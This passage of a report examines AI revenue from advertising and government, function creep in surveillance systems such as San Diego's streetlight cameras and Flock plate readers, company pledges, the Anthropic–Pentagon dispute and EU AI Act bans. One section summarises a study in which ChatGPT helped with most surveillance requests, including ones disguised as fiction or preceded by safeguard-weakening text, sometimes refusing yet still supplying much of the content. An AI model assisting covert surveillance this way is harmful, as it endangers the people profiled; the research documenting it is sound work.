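Both companies depend on AI to earn this money. Software predicts how likely each person is to click on an ad or buy something, and the auction uses those predictions to decide which ad appears. Similar software ranks the posts and videos that keep people looking. In 2013, Google engineers published a detailed account of their system for predicting clicks, which already learned from billions of past examples. If such systems count as AI, the technology's first major commercial success was choosing which ads to show.

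But only part of the $491 billion is AI revenue, because advertisers also pay for the audience. Newspapers sold ads without predicting anything about individual readers. A narrower estimate counts only the revenue that AI adds. In mid-2025, Meta told investors that one new model for choosing ads had raised purchases and similar responses by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook. The combined gain from all such upgrades is unknown. If it were 10 percent of what the companies would otherwise have earned, AI would have added about $45 billion.

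| What counts as AI revenue | Total | From advertising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | $118 billion | $3 billion | 2.5% |
| The same, plus an assumed 10% gain in Google's and Meta's ad revenue | $163 billion | $48 billion | 29% |
| The same, plus all of Google's and Meta's ad revenue | $609 billion | $494 billion | 81% |

The table mixes full-year figures for 2025 with annualized figures from late 2026, and it omits Microsoft, Amazon, many smaller sellers and Google's own sales of AI to businesses. More precise data would change the numbers but could hardly close the gap between 2.5 and 81 percent, which comes from different definitions of AI. People who expect surveillance and manipulation to dominate are usually thinking of the last row, while people who dismiss the idea are usually thinking of the first.

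Advertising also isn't all surveillance. About $225 billion of Google's total came from search, where ads are chosen in large part by the words a person has just typed. Without search ads, advertising supplies 44 percent of the $609 billion. Most of this non-search advertising is surveillance as defined here, because it relies on stored data about each person. The accounts don't show how much of it is manipulation.

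The content claim is about profit, and the profit data support it better. Among Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the only large and lasting profits come from advertising. Meta's operating profit was about 41% of its revenue in 2025, and the Google division that includes advertising had about the same margin. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion.

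Two things weaken that comparison. Young companies lose money partly because they are spending to grow, and Rijo reports that Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Also, an American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so some of its profit reflects market power that it might have had with any business model. In Acemoglu's terms, a high markup can come from the seller's market position as well as from the technology.

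Much of the gain from using AI for programming and office work also goes to customers. If a bank pays Anthropic $10 million and saves $30 million in wages, the bank's $20 million net gain appears in its own accounts, not in AI revenue.

### What governments and armed forces spend

No public source gives government spending as a share of all AI revenue, but the available figures suggest the share is small at the leading chatbot companies. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI were paid the full $200 million within one year, that would be 0.4 percent of its current revenue. Agencies also buy AI through cloud companies and contractors, so the real share is probably higher.

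The military accounts for most of the American government's spending on AI. Researchers at the Brookings Institution examined federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the contracts' potential value, which assumes that the government takes up every option, rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The Defense Department accounted for about 95 percent of the later figure. The government had actually committed much less, $675 million.

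Military spending on AI is larger if weapons are included. The Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, about 11 percent of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $1.2 billion was for software. Counting a drone's engine as AI spending inflates the military share, just as counting ad revenue that comes from having an audience, as a newspaper's does, inflates advertising's share. Leaving out secret budgets understates the military share by an unknown amount.

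Some suppliers depend mainly on government customers. Palantir, which builds data systems for soldiers, police and companies, earned about 41 percent of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 from the US government. Hikvision, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, sells to police forces as well as to shops and factories. Its 2024 revenue was about $13 billion, less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit was 13 percent of revenue, compared with 30 percent at Meta in 2025. By these figures, direct surveillance is a solid business, but not the largest or most profitable one in AI.

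### Whether early revenue predicts later revenue

A defender of the content claim can reply that chatbots are young and that their first customers needn't be their most important ones. Judging by its accounts, Google looked like a software supplier in early 2000, because it earned much of its income by licensing its search engine to other websites. Advertising then supplied 77 percent of its revenue in 2001 and 97 percent by 2003.

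ChatGPT's advertising has also grown faster than Google's or Facebook's did. Google first took in $1 billion in a year in 2003, about three years after it began selling ads, and Facebook did so in 2010, six years after its founding. OpenAI reached an annualized rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, finds the parallel loose, though he thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat their growth. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's is an annualized rate rather than a full year's revenue. OpenAI also already had an audience when it started selling ads, while Google and Facebook had to build theirs as they learned to sell them.

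ChatGPT's advertising revenue could still grow a lot. Even at the Cyber Monday pace, ChatGPT earns about $2.50 a year in advertising for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta earned about $56 in 2025 for each of the 3.5 billion people who use its apps daily. If ChatGPT matched that, it would earn $67 billion a year from ads, more than OpenAI's current total revenue.

Some of the growth so far came from opening ad sales to new countries, which OpenAI will run out of. Advertisers could buy from one country in April and from 63 by 24 September, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. EconoTimes notes that nobody has verified whether the Cyber Monday pace lasted. Advertisers also often test a new medium with money they later withdraw, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the milestone,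 advertising agencies were saying online that the ads weren't performing.

Other uses are growing quickly too, from a much larger base. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $22 billion annualized. ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue rose by at most $2 billion in the three months after August. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

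This growth surprised specialists. In June, PitchBook cautiously estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 140 percent of what they had spent a year before, with an upper limit of 170 percent. Anthropic reported about 900 percent for September in its filing. The two may define the measure differently, but a gap that large suggests that forecasts for any line of AI revenue deserve little trust. Business revenue could also fall. Rolfes describes Anthropic's income as repeatable but not necessarily under contract, and some companies have balked at bills that rose from almost nothing to $10 million.

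OpenAI forecasts $100 billion in advertising revenue in 2030, but advertising's share of its total revenue will depend on how fast the rest of the business grows. If other revenue doubled by then, from about $48 billion to $96 billion, advertising would make up 51 percent of the total. If other revenue grew fivefold, advertising would make up 29 percent. Both outcomes are plausible for a company that sold almost nothing before 2022, so advertising's current share of 4 to 6 percent is a poor guide to its share in 2030.

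Advertising may still become the most profitable use of chatbots, as the reply suggests. If it does, the most profitable use will not have come first, because OpenAI sold ChatGPT subscriptions for three years before it sold ads in ChatGPT.

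## Case reports of AI systems turned to new purposes

Sales figures show what a customer bought but not how they later used it. If a city buys cameras to manage traffic and its police become the main users, the seller's accounts still list a traffic product. Testing the drift claim therefore requires following individual systems after the sale. Journalists, auditors and campaigners have done this one case at a time, mostly for systems that police use.

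Function creep tends to follow a sequence. An organization collects data for one purpose. A second use then costs very little, because the organization has already paid for the equipment. Someone new, often the police after a serious crime, asks for access. Finally, the people in charge change the rule that limited the data to its original purpose, or interpret that rule more broadly.

### How San Diego's streetlights became police cameras

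On 13 December 2016, San Diego's council approved an agreement with General Electric for "intelligent streetlights", according to the San Diego Police Department's rules for using them. Cities Today reports that the city began installing 3,200 of them in 2017, in a $30 million project meant to save energy and improve parking and traffic. The lights contained cameras, but the project director told the press that they weren't capturing video. Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance* notes that the council didn't ask about surveillance, although the contract pointed to video cameras and gave the vendor ownership of all processed data. Councilman Chris Cate told Voice of San Diego that he remembered hearing at a briefing that police could not get the raw footage.

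The police could get the footage for almost nothing. According to a City of San Diego fact sheet (2019), each streetlight stored its own video and recorded over it every five days, so a detective who asked in time didn't have to buy or install anything. Police leaders first asked for footage in mid-2018, after a killing in the Gaslamp Quarter. Jeffrey Jordon, the police officer who became the program's main advocate, said he was "hooked" from then on. The council had never voted on police use. The police wrote their own procedure, and by May 2019 the city was telling residents that officers could request footage when investigating serious crimes.

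Public opposition reversed this for a while. In September 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, ordered the cameras off until the city had rules for them. In its 2021–22 term, the San Diego Grand Jury, a panel of citizens that examines local government, urged the city to restore police use immediately, even if the new privacy board had not yet started work. The city passed its rules in 2022. In November 2023 the City of San Diego (2023) announced a five-year agreement for 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers, this time openly for the police. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) allows officers to use the footage for felony property crime and internal personnel investigations as well as violent crime. The privacy board now has some influence. McAndrew's *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements* (2025) reports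 that, at the board's suggestion, the police reviewed their plate reader policy against California's limits on sharing such data.

San Diego's streetlights are a clear example of drift, because a system for saving energy and managing traffic became one for investigating people. That change came in 2018 because the police wanted evidence and the footage already existed, not because of profit. Only the 2018 change was function creep, since in 2023 the council knew it was buying police cameras and voted for them after years of argument.

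### License plate readers and immigration enforcement

The American company Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph every passing car. Its AI reads the license plate and notes the make, color and details such as a roof rack, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate number. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports that Flock markets the product mainly to small towns, for purposes such as solving carjackings and finding missing people.

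Each police department can let other departments search its cameras, and many share them nationwide. Officers have to type a reason for each search, and the system logs it. In May 2025 404 Media reported on a log from Danville, Illinois, covering the previous 11 months. It contained millions of searches, and officers had given reasons related to immigration for more than 4,000 of them. Local police around the country had run searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests people for deportation.

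Illinois authorized license plate readers in 2020 for investigating expressway shootings and other crimes, and in 2023 it banned sharing the data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 local agencies, WAND reports. In August 2025 he announced that Flock, a plate reader company, had given U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data.

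Flock made that decision itself, as part of a pilot program. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, reports that the company admitted it had not created separate permissions for federal users but denied breaking the law, which sets no specific penalties. The audit established that the border agency had access, but not what the access was for. Giannoulias didn't say that the agency was looking for immigrants, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*.

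*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, uses records from 35 jurisdictions in Washington State to describe how federal agents gained access to local agencies' Flock data. At least eight agencies appear to have enabled direct sharing with the US Border Patrol during 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it, and in a few cases local officers ran searches on behalf of federal agents. Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that the findings contained "many mischaracterizations and factual errors".

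It is hard to say who decided on this new use. Police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they hadn't known of the federal searches until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Yet Auburn and Lakewood are among the eight agencies that appear to have switched sharing on. A police department can apparently put its cameras to a new use by accepting a request in a settings menu, without its leaders noticing.

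Washington's legislature responded with a law, which the governor signed in March 2026. It bans the use of plate readers for immigration enforcement and requires agencies to record who accessed the data (Goldstein-Street, 2026, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*). The next day, the Pierce County sheriff's office switched off about 200 readers mounted on patrol cars, according to Gaitán. The office said it had no way to keep them from recording near schools, courts and places of worship, where the law forbids it. Elsewhere, dozens of cities have canceled their Flock contracts (Laperruque, 2026, *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*).

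Flock ended its federal pilots and now tells customers that sharing with federal agencies is off by default, according to Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*. A local officer can still run a search for a federal officer. In June 2026 San Francisco's police chief told the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) that an audit had found searches made at the request of federal and out-of-state agencies. Officers made about 300 such searches, in breach of state law, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. None mentioned immigration enforcement, police said in Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026). In New York, however, the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) documented that police in Nassau County and three other places ran searches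 explicitly for ICE.

Plate readers can also help ICE without anyone running a search. They compare each passing car with lists of wanted vehicles, including an "Immigration Violator" list that ICE alone compiles. The digital rights group EFF asked police agencies which lists they used. Of the 13 that answered, some had this list switched on and others had left it off. Police in Sparks, Nevada, used it even though their website listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

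Some of the new uses are trivial, though immigration has received the most attention. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, which made up over half of all their searches. Officers at 26 agencies used the network to look into noise complaints, and several agencies appear to have looked up job applicants.

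All of this is function creep, but it supports the drift claim less than the San Diego case does. That claim is about harmless products turning into surveillance tools, whereas Flock's cameras were surveillance tools from the start, and their use later expanded to new targets.

### Contact tracing, face recognition and office badges

In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, a system that traced contacts of people with COVID-19 using Bluetooth signals between phones. It involved no AI. Ministers promised that the data would be used only to trace infections, and almost 80 percent of residents joined. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, and the government disclosed that they had already done so in a murder case. The code had always applied, but the minister responsible for the app said he had overlooked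 it when he made his promise. After an outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. The government wound the program down in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance let police use face recognition to identify suspects in listed violent crimes by sending a still image to trained examiners. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that police had gone beyond these terms since early 2023 by receiving live alerts on their phones from a private nonprofit, Project NOLA. Its network of more than 200 cameras compared passersby with a watch list. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month before the report. City council members then proposed changing the ordinance to allow live use.

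A case from Moscow is more severe but less clear. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow metro, as a convenient way to pay fares that became a tool against dissent. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and they picked up some past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had yet begun. However, the metro was already using face recognition to find wanted people in 2020, and it didn't open face payment to all passengers until October 2021. If policing came first, the system wasn't turned from payment to policing, and face payment gave passengers a friendlier reason to hand over their photographs.

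Employers can reuse data with even fewer formalities. Office badges are meant to unlock doors, but in June 2023 Google told its staff that it would use badge records to track attendance and that absence could count in performance reviews. Management didn't need anyone's permission to do this. Neither this nor TraceTogether required AI, which suggests that function creep depends more on who holds the data than on how sophisticated the software is.

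### Asking ChatGPT to help with surveillance

Turning streetlights into police cameras required someone to grant access, but any user can ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with surveillance, and only the developer's safeguards can stop it from complying. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

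Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how readily ChatGPT gives help with surveillance and disinformation. The October 2026 study used 110 requests on subjects such as camera networks, monitoring software, profiles of individuals and disinformation. Half asked plainly, and the rest used tricks for getting around safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction or as a security exercise. Hussain submitted them through the free public website, without logging in, between March and May 2026.

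ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 percent. Hussain repeated the other 22 with a short opening text designed to weaken the safeguards, and ChatGPT then helped with 8 of them. It helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests, but the plain and disguised requests were for different things, so the higher count doesn't establish that the disguises worked.

ChatGPT helped least often with requests involving disinformation and censorship, which aren't surveillance as defined here. Excluding those, it helped with 29 of 44 plain requests, or 66 percent. In one answer, it described a product that would secretly profile employees and estimate how likely each was to file a complaint. It sometimes declined a request but then supplied much of what the user had asked for.

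The percentages apply only to this list of requests. Hussain did not try to draw a representative sample, and points out that no sample could cover everything people might ask. The study covers one product over a few weeks, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version answered. One person judged the replies, although two AI models agreed with that person in 84.5 to 95.5 percent of cases. The scores don't reflect how dangerous each answer was. Some requests were for things with ordinary uses, such as a camera system that checks truck drivers for fatigue, and much of the information is available elsewhere. Hussain argues that a chatbot still saves an unskilled user the work of gathering it, but leaves a comparison with web search to later research.

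### Systems that kept to their purpose

In April 2020, Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing system that left almost no data for the police to request. Each phone sent out random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every 10 to 20 minutes, and kept a list of the codes it received from nearby phones. People who tested positive could choose to publish the keys their phones had used to generate their codes. Every other phone downloaded the keys and checked them against its own list. No central computer received a record of who had met whom, and the companies barred apps that used the system from collecting location data.

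Germany used two contact-tracing designs at once. Its official app adopted the Apple and Google system, while many restaurants used a private app called Luca, which stored encrypted records of visits that a venue and the local health office could unlock together. After a man died from a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police had the health office unlock the guest list and contacted 21 of the guests as possible witnesses. German law prohibited this, and the prosecutors later apologized. The law failed to prevent it because the venue and the health office could still unlock the data, whereas the official app held no such list.

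Keeping data on phones meant that health officials couldn't see where infections were spreading, which is partly why Britain first tried a central design. It isn't perfectly safe either. In 2021 researchers found that some Android phones had stored the codes in a system log that certain preinstalled apps could read. The method also doesn't suit systems that need a central record, such as those police use to find out where a stolen car went last week.

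Deleting data quickly is a weaker limit for police systems. Washington's new law requires agencies to delete license plate data after 21 days unless they need it as evidence; the original bill set 72 hours. The 21-day limit is the shortest in any state where license plate cameras operate, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *License plate surveillance bill passes Senate* (2026). Deletion prevents anyone from reconstructing a year of someone's movements, but it doesn't limit live alerts, which need the data for only seconds. San Diego's five-day limit also didn't stop detectives from getting footage.

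Systems built for a narrow purpose can also keep to it. ACLU of Rhode Island's *Letter* (2026) opposes Flock cameras but acknowledges that the state's plate readers for tolls and traffic violations have generally captured only the plate, for one specific internal purpose. The concession is credible because it comes from a critic. The toll readers have likely stayed narrow because they aren't part of a network that thousands of outside officers can search. These cases fit Longo's recommendation that designers build in limits on what a system can be used for from the start. Promises to limit use are weaker because they bind only the people who made them, and those people can change their minds.

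### How often systems drift

No published study seems to have followed a defined set of AI systems from their introduction and recorded how many changed purpose. We can't estimate that number from case reports, because hardly anyone writes about systems that keep their original purpose, such as toll cameras still used only to collect tolls.

Sania and colleagues compared six systems in six countries, but they chose them partly because enough public documentation existed, and they set aside the features that might restrain misuse. Even in that selection, four of the six had policing or security as their declared purpose from the start. The other two were Sfera and an Amsterdam tool for detecting welfare fraud. The Amsterdam tool wasn't turned to a new purpose, because the city scrapped it after audits found bias.

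The Washington records come closest to a proper count. The Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 agencies, while the logs of at least six others showed no such searches, so it had searched roughly three quarters of these agencies. Searches labeled as immigration were a much smaller share of all searches in Danville's log, about 0.2 percent even if the "millions" in the log means only two million. The true share is probably higher, since officers often type vague reasons such as "investigation". Both figures cover a single company's product over less than a year.

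Even surveillance that nobody hides is poorly documented. In *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, Slobogin and Brayne (2022) found that almost two thirds of larger American police agencies used license plate readers, but that no one had a basic inventory of police surveillance technology. Contracts sometimes forbid disclosure, and police chiefs may not know how their own officers use a tool.

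The number of known cases involving a system depends on how well it records its use as well as how badly people have used it. Much is known about Flock because its software requires officers to give a reason for each search and keeps a log. People could have used a system without logs for purposes even further from its original one and left no evidence.

Some American cities now require police to list their surveillance technologies and state what each is for. Researchers could use those lists as a starting sample and check the same systems every year. But such a list would probably have missed San Diego's cameras in 2016, because the city had bought them as streetlights.

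## Company rules and laws meant to prevent these uses

If profit pulls companies toward using AI for surveillance, manipulation and war, they can be expected to weaken their own limits on these uses and fight the limits that governments impose. But companies also drop limits because a government pressures them, or because they believe their country needs the technology. And a limit that costs a company no money can last for decades without being evidence about the effect of profit. Interpreting each case therefore requires knowing how much the limit cost and who wanted it removed.

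### Three company pledges

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles in which it promised not to use AI to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Google's chief executive said that other work for the military would continue, so the pledge was narrower than a ban on military or surveillance contracts.

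The pledge was one reason Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion in October 2018. The company could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and it also lacked some of the required security certifications. In December 2022, with the pledge still in place, it won a share of the replacement contract.

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In the new text, introduced in *Responsible AI*, Google commits to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weighing benefits against risks. Google's reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Google did not mention revenue. The American privacy group EPIC objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025)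 that the new language is vague enough to allow weapons and surveillance work.

OpenAI's limit was broader but didn't last as long. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy barred users from acting to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI first said it wanted clear, universal principles, then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon research agency. Lucy Suchman, who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the change left room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the change could open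 a lucrative market. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon paused police use of its face recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. It hoped this "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Congress passed no such rules, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice". The pause applies only to comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. In January 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the service has many features that don't involve faces, and that nothing on the list broke the pause.

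Keeping this promise probably cost Amazon very little. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Rekognition's best-known police customers, was paying about $7 a month for it. Google and OpenAI dropped limits that kept them from much larger contracts. Three pledges are a tiny sample, but the difference fits the selection claim.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

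Anthropic kept two of its limits under far greater pressure. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years from July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the department to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a use it disliked.

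In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that the department regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Reading millions of location records by hand is impractical, but software that can read them could use legally bought data to work out where someone worships or whom they visit.

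The department argued that the government decides how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a security concern, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

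On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or force it to supply Claude under a law meant for essential goods. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally applied the label under two laws.

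Two courts have reached opposite results, one under each law. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The older of the two laws covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company had shown, and no one disputed, that it cannot access or change a model once the department has installed it.

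On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label 2-1. The newer law, from 2018, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that good intentions don't matter. It accepted that Anthropic has no hidden switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

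The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

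### What rival companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day Trump issued his order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

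OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limits mostly follow existing law. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. If those requirements were dropped, this sentence alone would prohibit nothing. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published passage gives a date for the main weapons directive, but it has no general wording that limits the other rules to their current versions. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data. Because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, the military could still gather information about Americans while looking for something else.

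OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were in one respect. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud service, with its own filters and with security-cleared staff involved, so it has some chance of noticing a violation, though outsiders do not. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits work, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance misleading at best.

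Other companies asked for fewer limits, at least in public. On 1 May the department announced agreements covering classified networks with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. DW counted seven companies, leaving out Oracle. The department said it would use their technology for "lawful operational use". Google had withdrawn its pledge 15 months earlier, and its terms now allow "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. The department has not released the contracts, so some may contain limits that outsiders cannot see. Warren complained that the department had ignored earlier requests from Congress for details.

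### Profit, state pressure and security

The Pentagon contract would have brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of its annualized revenue in February 2026. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because defense contractors and other customers would leave. The government's threat therefore gave Anthropic a much larger financial reason to give in than the contract revenue did.

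Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the threat. But the California court had suspended most of the government's measures in March, so this growth doesn't show what a full ban would have cost. The company's refusal, like its refusal to show ads, may also have attracted some customers.

The security argument is harder to judge. An army needs to know that its software will work during an operation, and a supplier that disapproves of some uses could train its next model to refuse them. But any AI supplier could do that, whatever its contract permits. The government also acted as if it trusted Anthropic more than it claimed to. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April several agencies began working with Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

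The earlier reversals at Google and OpenAI came before any public ultimatum of this kind. Both companies cited national security and stood to gain contracts, so their statements don't show whether they acted from conviction or commercial interest. The 2026 agreements are different because a government order had already set the main term. A state decided what companies could profitably sell, as with GPS and Chinese face recognition.

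This adds little support to the content claim. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use OpenAI's models for it. The department may have wanted the freedom to decide more than it wanted either prohibited use.

### Europe's bans on manipulation and biometric surveillance

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest binding limits. Since February 2025 it has prohibited several uses outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Several of the bans match the uses at issue here:

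- AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques, or exploits age, disability or poverty, to distort people's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or from security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
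- live face recognition by police in public places, except to find certain victims or suspects or to prevent a serious threat

Because the rule requires "significant harm," it leaves out a lot of manipulation. A chatbot that secretly steered people toward a sponsored novel, as in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, would probably not break it, although older European consumer law restricts hidden advertising. A chatbot that pushed payday loans on someone in financial distress might break it. The exceptions for police are also wide enough to justify installing cameras and software that officers could later use for other purposes. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

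In March 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and authorized police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Legal scholars and campaigners argued that this would violate the EU's AI Act, because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes that justify live recognition. The Act has weaker rules for identifying people later from recorded footage.

A 2026 amendment both tightened and loosened the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban, in force since 2 December, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Although nudification apps fall outside this report's definitions of surveillance and manipulation, they too harm people other than the paying customer. The publication *Indicator* estimated in 2025 that 85 nudification websites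 earned up to $36 million a year in total, which is enough to attract sellers but too little for the largest AI companies to compete over.

The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *The National Law Review*. These duties apply to many uses that the Act permits under conditions, including AI for police work, hiring and managing employees. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, while critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. Both may be right. The postponed duties affect more businesses than the Act's bans do, and it is too early to measure what the bans have changed.

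### Face recognition laws and their reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. More than a dozen others followed, most of them during the protests of 2020. Several governments later loosened their bans or let them expire. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and partly lifted the ban in July 2022, after a rise in killings. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it under conditions a year later. California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

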